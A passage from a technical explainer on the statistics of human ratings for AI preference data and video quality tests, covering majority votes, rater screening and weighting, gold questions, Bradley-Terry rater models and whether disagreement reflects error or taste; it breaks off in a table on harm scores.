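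The weak assumption here is that raters err independently, because some outputs fool most people. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where the worse answer sounds more confident. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 76.0% of the time and a majority of five 78.6%. A very large panel would be right about 75% of the time, less often than a panel of five, because it would almost always get the misleading pairs wrong. For such pairs, a developer should pay for fact-checking instead of more votes.

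A single label also gives no estimate of its own error. A pair on which 95% of raters would agree looks the same in the data as one on which 55% would. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate the average accuracy. If every label is right with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

where A is the share of pairs on which they agree. Agreement of 58% implies that labels are right 70% of the time. If that figure comes from 500 pairs, the interval for p runs from about 64% to 75%. A developer can therefore measure the noise in a dataset of 100,000 labels by having a second rater label a random 500 of the pairs. The estimate is too high if raters share the same mistakes, and it mixes easy pairs with hard ones.

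### More pairs or more labels per pair?

With a budget of 3,000 labels that are each right 70% of the time, a developer could label 3,000 pairs once, 1,000 pairs three times or 600 pairs five times. For training, labeling more pairs fewer times is usually the better starting point. Suppose a reward model has to learn from the labels that some feature, such as a worked example, makes an answer slightly more likely to be the better one. The strength of the evidence for this is roughly proportional to the number of pairs times (2p − 1)², where p is now the accuracy of the final label on each pair.

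| Use of 3,000 labels | Accuracy per pair | Equivalent number of single-label pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, one label each | 70% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 pairs, majority of three | 78.4% | about 2,020 |
| 600 pairs, majority of five | 83.7% | about 1,700 |

Part of the loss comes from throwing away the minority votes. If the developer trains on the share of votes instead of the winner, so that a 2–1 split counts for less than a 3–0 one, the 1,000 pairs are worth about 2,270 pairs rated once, which is still fewer than 3,000. This calculation also leaves out the wider range of topics that the extra pairs cover.

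The calculation assumes that a new pair costs no more than another label on an old one, and that errors are random. If a doctor has to write each medical prompt, or if there are few real user questions on a topic, several labels per pair may be the only way to use the budget. Repeated labels also let the developer drop pairs on which raters split evenly. Experiments are needed to find out how much noise a trained model can tolerate.

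The case for repeated labels is stronger for a test set. If the labels in a test set are right 70% of the time, even a perfect reward model will score only about 70% on it. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 62%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 66%. If each label is instead the majority vote of five raters, those scores rise to 70% and 77%. A larger test set with single labels could still show which of the two models is better, but it would badly understate how good both are, and nobody could tell the models' errors from the raters'. A developer also uses a test set many times, so the extra labels cost little per use. Gold questions need the same care, because a wrong answer in the key can count against every rater who answers correctly.

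To rank models, a developer needs many labels for each pair of models, but these don't have to come from the same prompts. Let σ_b² be the variance between prompts in how often raters prefer model A, and σ_w² the average variance between labels on the same prompt. With K prompts and r labels on each, the variance of the win rate is

σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(Kr)

For a fixed total of Kr labels, this is smallest when r = 1. Repeating labels makes sense if prompts are expensive. If preparing a prompt and its outputs costs c times as much as one label, the best number of labels per prompt is

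r = √(c σ_w²/σ_b²)

If σ_w² = 0.20, σ_b² = 0.05 and a prompt costs four times as much as a label, r is 4. Estimating the two variances requires a pilot with at least two labels on some of the prompts.

### Labels that share a prompt or a rater

The usual formula for a win rate treats every label as a separate piece of evidence. Labels on the same prompt are not separate, because they all depend on how well each model happened to answer it. With the variances above, 1,000 labels and a win rate near 50% give:

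| Prompts × labels on each | Interval if labels were independent | Interval allowing for shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |
| 200 × 5 | ±3.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 50 × 20 | ±3.1 points | ±6.8 points |

The 1,000 labels on 50 prompts are worth only about 208 independent ones. That is barely enough to detect a 60% preference.

Collecting many labels from each rater has the same effect. Suppose ten people supply 100 labels each, and how often they prefer model A varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, perhaps because some like long answers. The interval is then about ±6.9 points, compared with ±3.6 if 100 people supply ten labels each.

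Asking the same people again does not solve this. Pérez and colleagues had 20 raters score 110 video clips ten times each, to find out whether a company could replace a full panel with a few staff members who repeat the test. They report that three or four people with repetitions do about as well as a high-performing objective metric, which makes repeated scoring a quick way to prepare for a proper test. But as a rater scores a clip more times, the average approaches the clip's true quality plus that rater's bias. In earlier work that the researchers cite, these biases had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. If a rater's random error is 0.7 points, 30 scores from three people give an interval of ±0.46, compared with ±0.28 for 30 scores from 30 people.

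A developer can get a reliable confidence interval without knowing the variances by using the bootstrap, which resamples the data. It's important to resample whole prompts instead of single labels. For an evaluation with 50 prompts, the program draws 50 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each prompt's labels. It calculates the win rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the win rates as the interval. If the models' relative performance varies from prompt to prompt, the win rates spread out and the interval widens.

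*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of image generators, used this method. Six graduate students rated images from nine models on 50 prompts in each of two languages, with three ratings per image. To test how well the human ranking of the models matched an automatic one, the researchers drew 50 prompts in each of 20,000 resamples and kept every model's images and ratings for them. The rank correlation was 0.983 in both languages, which means that the two rankings differed only by one swap of neighbouring models. The interval ran from 0.950 to 0.983, so the match does not seem to depend on a few prompts.

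That interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of raters. A developer can resample both, which tends to make the interval slightly too wide. With only six raters, this is still unreliable, because six people are too few to show how much raters differ, just as five clips are too few to show how much a codec's quality varies. A developer can fix this by recruiting more raters and collecting fewer ratings from each.

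Public leaderboards face the same problem on a larger scale. Arena's ranking method, introduced in a 2024 paper, fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and calculates confidence intervals as if each vote were independent. If some users vote many times, or many users ask similar questions, those intervals are too narrow. Resampling users instead of individual votes would show how much wider the intervals should be.

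## How are unreliable raters found and handled?

A larger panel reduces the effect of careless scores but does not eliminate it. Some people click at random, misread the scale or lose concentration halfway through, and a software fault can attach a careful person's scores to the wrong clips. After the session, broadcast engineers look for unreliable raters by comparing each person's scores with those of the rest of the panel. They then discard all of a suspect rater's scores or give them less weight.

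### The kurtosis rule

The older method in BT.500 counts how often a rater's score is far from everyone else's. For each clip, the laboratory calculates the mean score, the standard deviation S and the kurtosis, which shows how much of the spread comes from a few extreme scores:

kurtosis = m₄ / m₂²

Here m₂ is the average squared distance from the mean and m₄ is the average fourth power of that distance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, ITU treats the scores as normal and counts any score at least 2S from the mean as extreme. Otherwise the limit is √20 S, or about 4.5S. Both limits are based on a 5% rate, since about 5% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, and at most 5% of any distribution lies more than √20 standard deviations from it.

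The laboratory then has two counts for each rater, P for extremely high scores and Q for extremely low ones. If the rater scored L clips, the laboratory rejects the rater when both of these hold:

(P + Q) / L > 0.05 and |P − Q| / (P + Q) < 0.3

Suppose a rater scores 100 clips and is far above the panel on four and far below it on three. These extreme scores make up 7% of the total, and their imbalance is (4 − 3)/7, or about 0.14, so the laboratory rejects the rater. Another rater is far above the panel on 12 of 100 clips and never far below it. The extreme scores make up 12% of the total, but their imbalance is 12/12, or 1, so the laboratory keeps this rater.

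The imbalance condition keeps steadily lenient or harsh raters from being rejected, since they may still put the clips in the right order. It can also keep raters whose scores are worthless from being rejected. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had shuffled four raters' scores among the clips. All four had more than 5% extreme scores, but the rule rejected only three of the raters because the fourth's extreme scores were too unevenly split between high and low.

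ITU restricts the rule to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20 people, and says to apply it only once. Each rejection narrows the spread of the remaining scores, so a second round could make ordinary raters look extreme.

In panels of the size that ITU recommends for the rule, no score can exceed the wider limit of √20 (about 4.47) standard deviations from the mean. In a panel of N people, the largest possible distance is (N − 1)/√N standard deviations, which is 4.25 for 20 people and does not pass √20 until the panel has 22 members. If 17 of 18 raters give a clip a 5 and the last gives it a 1, the kurtosis is about 16, so the wider limit applies, but the odd score is only 4.0 standard deviations from the mean. The rule therefore cannot count any score on clips like this, where the mistake is most obvious.

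### Correlation with the panel

A simpler check is to correlate each rater's scores with the panel's mean scores. A rater who clicks at random will have a correlation near zero, but scoring every clip one point too low doesn't affect the correlation. The rater in the Pinson study who judged the programmes instead of the picture quality had a correlation of only 0.09.

BT.500 and P.910 set the cut-off differently. Under BT.500, the laboratory calculates both an ordinary correlation and a rank correlation for each rater and keeps the lower one. It rejects anyone at or below 0.85 in DSCQS tests, or 0.7 in single-stimulus and DSIS tests. If the panel's average correlation minus one standard deviation is lower than that threshold, it becomes the threshold, so that a difficult test doesn't eliminate half the panel. P.910 uses a fixed threshold of 0.75. The laboratory removes the raters below it,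 recalculates the means without them and repeats the check until everyone left passes.

The correlation depends on the clips as well as the rater. If true quality varies between clips with a standard deviation of σ_q and the rater's random error is σ_e, the correlation with true quality is about

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

A rater with a random error of 0.65 points reaches a correlation of 0.86 when the clips' quality has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but only 0.52 when it is 0.4. The same careful rater would therefore pass a threshold set between those values in the first test and fail it in the second. Anchor clips at both ends of the scale raise every rater's correlation, but the ITU notes that they also shrink the differences between raters. A fixed threshold works best when the clips cover most of the scale.

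### A simulated comparison

In a real test, nobody knows for certain which raters were careless, so Viola and Janowski simulated panels in which they did know (*A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*, 2025). Each panel had 24 raters and 160 clips, made by compressing 16 source clips with two codecs at five levels each. They drew the raters' biases and random errors from values estimated for 423 people in real experiments. They then shuffled some raters' scores among the clips, much as the Netflix fault had done.

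The P.910 version of correlation screening caught every fully shuffled rater, even when shuffled raters outnumbered the others. In a panel of unusually precise raters, the kurtosis rule caught a single shuffled rater about 90% of the time, but it caught none when 17 of the 24 were shuffled. Random scores widen the spread, so when there are many of them, no rater is far from the mean relative to that spread. Neither method rejected many good raters.

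The researchers also measured how often a significance test detected a real difference between the two codecs. For panels of typical raters, the results were:

| | Codecs 0.074 points apart | Codecs 0.113 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shuffled | 78% | 98% |
| Worst case with up to 10 shuffled raters, no screening | 20% | 33% |
| Same, with the kurtosis rule | 36% | 61% |
| Same, with correlation screening | 60% | 88% |

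With ten fully shuffled raters and no screening, the mean opinion scores were typically off by 0.52 points. The kurtosis rule reduced the error to 0.27, and correlation screening reduced it further.

Viola and Janowski advise against the kurtosis rule. Their test somewhat disadvantaged the rule, because a panel of 24 is larger than ITU intends for it. The test also favored correlation screening, because the clips covered the whole scale and every fault consisted of shuffled scores, which weaken a correlation more than most human carelessness does. But the kurtosis rule has trouble with several bad raters at once because of how it works, and it missed a bad rater in the Netflix case.

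### Weighting raters instead of rejecting them

Rejection wastes data when a rater was careless for only part of a session. Li and colleagues proposed a method that keeps everyone and gives less weight to inconsistent raters. They assume that

score = quality + rater bias + rater inconsistency × noise

where the noise is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rater whose scores are random simply has a very large inconsistency. The calculation goes in steps:

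1. Average the scores for each item.
2. Estimate each rater's bias as the average difference between the rater's scores and those item averages.
3. Subtract the item's average and the rater's bias from each score. The standard deviation of what remains, v, is the rater's inconsistency.
4. Recalculate each item's average, after subtracting the biases and weighting each rater by 1/v².
5. Update the biases and repeat from step 3 until the averages stop changing.

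Suppose three raters score four items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Bias | v | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Rater B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Rater C | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.37 | 1 |
| Plain mean | 3.67 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 | | | |
| Weighted mean | 4.22 | 3.67 | 2.33 | 1.78 | | | |

The plain means put item 2 first. Rater A averages 3.5, which is 0.5 above the overall mean of 3, so A's bias is 0.5. Rater B's is −0.5. Subtracting the item's mean and A's bias from A's score on item 1 leaves 5 − 3.67 − 0.5 = 0.83. The average square of these remainders is 0.47 for both A and B. C's is 1.89, four times as large, so C gets a quarter of the weight that A and B each get. With the biases removed and the weights applied, item 1's mean is (4 × 4.5 + 4 × 4.5 + 1 × 2) / 9 = 4.22, which moves it into first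 place.

Once their biases are removed, A and B agree exactly, so C's influence keeps shrinking. After a second pass the weights are 64:64:1, and a few more passes remove C's influence almost entirely. In very small panels, two people who happen to agree can therefore cause a third person's scores to be almost ignored. In a full panel scoring dozens of clips, no two people agree so perfectly, and the weights stabilize.

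Li and colleagues compared weighting with plain averages and older standard procedures on 22 public datasets, and weighting gave the narrowest confidence intervals. On the Netflix dataset, the intervals averaged 0.62 points for plain means, 0.54 after the kurtosis rule and 0.44 with weighting. The 0.44 figure assumes that every clip's score is equally certain, and estimating the uncertainty separately for each clip raised it to 0.57. When the researchers shuffled a growing share of ten raters' scores, the error rose steadily under the older methods but levelled off under weighting. Viola and Janowski found weighting about as accurate as correlation screening. But weighting does not produce a cleaned set of individual scores, so correlation screening is the better choice for a laboratory that needs those for a t-test.

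BT.500 now includes the method for use in difficult conditions, such as online tests and tests spread over several laboratories, and suggests using the estimated inconsistencies to decide which raters to invite again. For anyone programming the method, Li and colleagues are a better guide than the printed text of BT.500 on two details. The printed formula for inconsistency uses raw scores instead of the remainders. In the example, this would give A the least weight just for being lenient. ITU's sample code uses the remainders. The printed instructions for the confidence interval divide by √N twice, which makes the interval far too narrow.

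### Checking raters who only choose

The kurtosis rule doesn't work for preference labels. Each choice is recorded as a 0 or a 1, and whether a rater is "above" the panel depends only on which output comes first in the file. Most pairs also have too few labels. With five or fewer, even a lone dissenter is less than two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would not count that label as an outlier.

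The obvious substitute is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this takes so much checking. They assume that a rater labels a share η of the pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is then

agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clearly careful raters and the expert favour the same outputs. If both would choose the better output 80% of the time, c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert on 68% of pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of them agrees on 64%. To tell these two apart, with a 5% risk of passing the careless one and a 20% risk of failing the careful one, the expert has to check about 1,070 labels.

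Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the best possible expert check could perform on four preference datasets. On three of them, that check needed 100 to 500 labels per rater to reach a reasonable error rate, because most pairs were close. Careful and careless labels were easier to tell apart in the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear. Checking several hundred labels is hardly practical if a rater produces 1,000 a week, and a developer with enough expert time to do it could have the experts label the pairs instead.

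The researchers propose showing raters some pairs twice instead. If a careful rater repeats an earlier choice 90% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so 82% of the time. About 120 repeated pairs are enough to detect that difference without an expert. The method's weakness is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will repeat every choice, even if the sides are swapped.

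### Gold questions

Gold questions avoid the problem of close pairs. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that a gold question must have a certain answer, since a wrong answer to a close call doesn't show that a rater is unreliable. They also say that it must look like all the other questions, or raters will be careful only when they recognize a gold question.

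To find such questions cheaply, the researchers selected the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the existing label for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. Some of the selected labels will still be wrong, so the researchers suggest having experts review them. Without that review, a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will add its most confident mistakes to the answer key.

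Liu and colleagues tested the second requirement on Prolific. Ninety raters each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the raters saw ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of gold question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one |
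|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both types of check separated better raters from worse ones, the ordinary-looking questions by 11.1 points and the instructions by 7.0. That 4.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its sampling error is at least 5 points. There is still a sound argument for ordinary-looking questions, because a rater can follow an instruction such as "select Response 2" without comparing the responses. Passing that check is therefore weak evidence of how well the rater compares them.

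Two gold questions are also too few to judge a person. Someone who answers each correctly 90% of the time will miss at least one 19% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 17, a careful rater who is right 95% of the time passes 98% of the time, and someone who clicks at random almost never passes. A rater who guesses on half the questions and answers the rest as carefully still passes about 16% of the time, so adding up results over several weeks helps catch such raters. The developer also needs new gold questions regularly, because raters can learn to recognize a small set and share the answers.

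### Pay that depends on the checks

Both papers also study how to set pay based on the results. In their models, the developer can't see how careful the rater is and has only a noisy result from n checks, while the rater weighs the extra pay against the extra effort. The benchmark is what the developer would gain if it could observe the rater's care perfectly.

A common scheme pays a fixed bonus to every rater who passes. Its shortfall from the benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay instead rises linearly with the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 to 400 checks therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. The bonus does worse because more checks make the outcome more predictable, so a rater safely above the pass mark can put in less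 effort until they are close to it, and may then miss the bonus through bad luck. With linear pay, each additional careful label earns a little more.

These theorems apply to raters who dislike risk and know exactly how the developer calculates their pay. The Prolific experiment offered a bonus for correct answers to gold questions but did not compare payment schemes, so it doesn't show how large the advantage would be in practice. The theory gives a good reason to improve the checks before changing the pay, because more informative checks reduce the shortfall under both schemes.

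### Bradley-Terry models with a term for each rater

Instead of testing raters separately, a developer can estimate their reliability and the quality of the outputs from the same labels, as Li and colleagues do for scores. Such a model adds a sensitivity β and an order bias b for each rater i to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater i picks left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i(s_left − s_right) + b_i)))

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a sensitivity, β, between −1 and 1, and leaves out the order bias. When one output leads by 1 point, a rater with β = 1 follows the ordinary formula and picks it 73% of the time. A rater with β = 0 is guessing, and one with β = −1 picks the worse output 73% of the time, perhaps because they misread the instructions. Labels from raters with negative sensitivity are still useful because the model learns to reverse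 them.

When two outputs are close, a label's influence on their estimated scores is proportional to the square of the rater's sensitivity, β², so a rater with half the sensitivity counts for a quarter as much. This corresponds to the 1/v² weights for scores. The order bias, b, is similar to the bias in Li and colleagues' model. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) assumes that b is exactly zero for most raters, since a careful rater should not be influenced by which side an output appears on, and looks for the few raters whose b is not zero.

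Another way to describe an unreliable rater is as someone who follows the ordinary formula with probability q and guesses otherwise. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use this version. The two descriptions barely differ on close pairs, but they do on easy ones:

| Lead of the better output | Careful rater | Sensitivity of 0.5 | Guesses half the time |
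|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% correct | 56% correct | 56% correct |
| 4 | 98% correct | 88% correct | 74% correct |

Low sensitivity suggests that a rater is trying but can't see small differences, whereas guessing suggests that the rater isn't paying attention. Errors on easy pairs therefore suggest inattention, which is another reason to use gold questions with obvious answers.

To fit their model, Aczel and colleagues repeatedly estimate the probability that each label was a real judgement:

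trust = q y / (q y + (1 − q)/2)

Here y is the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores. For a rater with q = 0.8, a choice with a probability of 90% gets a trust of 0.88, while one with a probability of 10% gets 0.44. The program then updates the outputs' scores, weighting each label by its trust, updates each rater's q, and repeats. A rater who often contradicts the others gradually loses influence, label by label.

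Aczel and colleagues report more robust rankings than those from models that treat all raters alike, and Shejole and colleagues report good results even when many raters give random or reversed answers. Two of the three researchers on the Aczel paper worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of ranking and paid for one of the datasets. Both papers mostly deal with a fixed set of items that raters compare many times, which is close to ranking models on a leaderboard but very different from RLHF training data.

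### How much overlap the models need

A rater's reliability can be measured only when there is other evidence of what the label should have been. If every pair comes from a new prompt and has a single label, the model can fit any label by scoring the chosen output higher, so the fit gives no information about the rater.

Two labels on each pair are still not enough to separate the raters. Suppose raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂ and make independent errors. Their rate of agreement A₁₂ satisfies

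2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the developer cannot tell whether both raters are mediocre or one is good and the other bad. A third rater who shares pairs with both gives three equations for three unknowns:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of their shared pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which means rater 1 is right 90% of the time. Rater 2 is right 80% of the time and rater 3 60%. But with 200 shared pairs, each agreement rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points, so 56% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The calculation becomes usable with more raters and more overlap.

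Only some of the pairs need labels from more than one rater. If 40 raters each supply 2,500 labels, 125 of each rater's labels (5%) can go to a common pool of 1,000 pairs. Each pair in the pool then gets five labels, and each rater shares pairs with many others. The remaining 95,000 labels can go to new pairs. The pool should resemble the rest of the work, because a rater who is reliable on cooking questions may be guessing on code.

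The comparisons must also connect the items to one another. If half the raters compare only outputs A, B and C, and the rest compare only D, E and F, no calculation can place A relative to D. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), CrowdBT, a 2013 model that estimates each rater's reliability, handles sparse data by adding an imaginary item and an imaginary perfect rater, who prefers that item once and rejects it once against every real item. This keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, but it adds no evidence about how A compares with D.

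A reward model can partly replace overlap, because it predicts each label from patterns in the others. The developer can then look for raters whose labels the model predicts badly. Such a rater may be careless, or may be the only one who catches a kind of error that the model has not learned to recognize.

### When most raters share an error

All these methods compare a rater with the other raters, except for gold questions and expert checks, which rely on someone else's answers. Shejole and colleagues point out that multiplying all the output scores by a constant and dividing all the sensitivities by it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If the constant is −1, every score and sensitivity changes sign. The developer therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether a panel is careful or consistently prefers worse outputs, and has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

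In practice, raters are more likely to share a weakness on some pairs than to get everything backwards. Suppose the worse answer is longer and more confident in 30% of pairs. Seven out of ten raters always fall for it, and are right 90% of the time on the other pairs. The remaining three check the facts and are right 90% of the time on every pair. The results look like this:

| | Agreement with the majority | Actually right |
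|---|---|---|
| Seven raters who fall for confident answers | about 93% | 63% |
| Three raters who check the facts | about 66% | 90% |

A developer who drops everyone below 75% agreement will remove the three best raters, and a Bradley-Terry model with sensitivities will give those three less weight. Repeated pairs will not expose the other seven, because they make the same mistake each time. In the four-item example, rater C would lose almost all influence even if A and B had both missed a fault that C noticed.

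Adding a term for a specific bias to the model helps only when raters differ in that bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of hiring evaluators who more often judge men to be the better candidates. A model can include a separate gender-bias term for each evaluator, but if all of them favour men equally, the labels look the same as they would if the men really were better. Li and colleagues likewise note that bias in scores can be measured only relative to the panel, and they suggest recruiting from a more representative group if a whole panel turns out to be biased.

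Correlation screening could find raters whose scores had been shuffled, even when they were the majority, because their errors were independent and the panel's average still followed the true quality. To find errors that raters share, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel. For factual mistakes, the developer can use gold questions in which the wrong answer is longer and more confidently worded, with an answer key checked against reliable sources. On questions of taste, an outvoted rater may have different preferences.

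## Is disagreement an error or a difference of taste?

A mean opinion score is a sound estimate only if the raters all judge roughly the same quantity and differ because of bias and noise. Pinson and Janowski (2014), in *AGH/NTIA*, describe this as the assumption behind automatic rater screening, which treats every clip as having one true quality that all raters agree on. If so, dropping a good rater by mistake does little harm, while keeping a bad one does a lot. Behavioural scientists usually prefer to keep everyone's data unless there is a compelling reason to exclude someone, since nobody knows why people respond differently.

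Treating disagreement as error is a good approximation for compressed video. Hardly anyone likes blocky pictures, and panels in different countries rank clips in nearly the same order. The assumption is much less safe when people compare a blunt chatbot answer with a gentle one. Two careful people can choose differently, and a method designed to remove errors may remove one of their opinions.

### What 63% agreement can mean

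Suppose two raters label the same pairs and choose the same output 63% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and the raters make independent errors at the same rate, the conversion that turned 58% agreement into 70% accuracy makes each label right about 75% of the time, and the developer can reduce the errors by paying for more labels. But two raters can also agree 63% of the time without anyone making a mistake:

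| What the raters are like | Two raters agree | One rater repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a right answer, and each label is right 75.5% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| Nobody makes mistakes, and every pair divides people 75.5% to 24.5% | 63% | 100% |
| Nobody makes mistakes, everyone agrees on 26% of pairs, and the rest divide people evenly | 63% | 100% |

In the second and third rows, the 75% accuracy figure is meaningless because no label is wrong. A majority vote is especially harmful in the third row, where it picks an arbitrary winner for about three-quarters of the pairs.

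The last column suggests a way to separate these cases, which is to ask the same people again.

### Repeated items

For scores, one more term in the rater model shows what repeats add:

score = quality + rater bias + taste + noise

Taste here means a rater's steady liking for an item, beyond the panel's opinion of it and the rater's general leniency, or bias. Taste can't be separated from noise if each rater scores an item only once. When a rater scores the item again, only the noise changes, so the variance of the noise is half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores. If that average is 0.60, the noise variance is 0.30. If the variance between raters is 0.64 after removing bias, the remaining 0.34 is taste.

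A similar calculation works for choices. Suppose each rater has a steady preference on every pair but sometimes records the opposite one by mistake. Let W be how often a rater repeats a choice, B how often two raters agree, and S how often their steady preferences match. Then

2B − 1 = (2S − 1)(2W − 1)

Suppose two raters agree with each other on 63% of pairs (B). If a rater who judges the same pair twice also gives the same answer 63% of the time (W), then the share of pairs on which two raters have the same underlying preference (S) is 100%, and all the disagreement is error. If W is 80% instead, S is 72%, so two raters want different things on the other 28% of pairs. With 500 pairs behind each of B and W, the 95% interval for that 72% runs from about 64% to 79%.

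Both calculations count a mistake as taste if the rater makes it every time or repeats it from memory.

Pinson and Janowski designed a test to learn more from repeated clips than the consistency check that ITU suggests does. Their 28 raters saw some clips three or six times, mixed with many others to disguise the purpose. One rater, an expert, knew the purpose and tried to repeat every earlier score exactly. Two others had instructions to score the content as well as the picture, so that the data would contain known misunderstandings of the task. One aim was to help develop a screening method that catches such mistakes but allows for differences of opinion.

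Results from Pérez and colleagues, whose raters scored videos over ten rounds, suggest that differences of taste exist even in video. Every rater still changed at least 10% of their scores in the tenth round. Averaging a rater's scores from the first four or five rounds raised their correlation with the panel's scores to about 0.9, but adding more rounds did not improve it significantly. If bias and random noise that varied from round to round were the only sources of disagreement, the correlation should have kept rising almost to 1.

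Pérez and colleagues also found that people who were generous about one kind of footage could be harsh about another. Some of the lasting difference may still come from memory, since the researchers note that successive rounds were not independent.

### How steady are preferences between AI outputs?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers an unusually direct test because participants rated answers meant for them. They compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

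| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Differences in taste between people cannot explain these changes, because each person is compared only with themselves. An AI model had also selected pairs with substantial differences, so the changes did not arise because the answers were nearly identical. If mistakes are equally likely each time, repeating 68% of choices means that a single label matches the person's steady preference about 80% of the time. That estimate is probably a little low, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change even though the person had not reversed their choice.

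Strong preferences should be steadier than slight ones. The table shows a 15-point gap in that direction, but with so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37 points. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner data but leaves out the close calls, where choosing the right answer may be hardest for an assistant.

Raters can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*) asked eight raters to score the similarity of the two AI responses in each pair from 1 to 5. Each rater saw three pairs a second time, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other items in between. The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected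 by chance.

| Type of similarity | Same score on repeat | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.61 |

When raters scored an item again, no score changed by more than one point. Individual raters were about as consistent with themselves on meaning as on form, but they agreed with one another much less on meaning. They probably had steady but different ideas of when two texts mean the same thing.

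This disagreement is closer to raters reading "helpful" in different ways, rather than carelessness or taste, and a clearer definition could reduce it. The evidence is modest, because people can remember their scores across a gap of 12 items, and judging similarity is a different task from choosing a favourite.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether some labels reflect any preference at all. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and artifacts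 such as misreading the task.

To look for these in existing data, the researchers needed cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, a collection of scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were. A program converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, about one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores.

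By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and responses. Most of the others had the same prompt but different responses, so the rater had good reason to give different scores. In the paper's robustness check, which uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. The true rate of contradiction could be far from any of these figures.

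The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in meaning, so one prompt in each deserved a higher harm score. The other three pairs made equivalent requests in different words, and 29% of raters' scores for them differed by more than 15 points. That is a better estimate of the effect of wording, but the three pairs behaved very differently:

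| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
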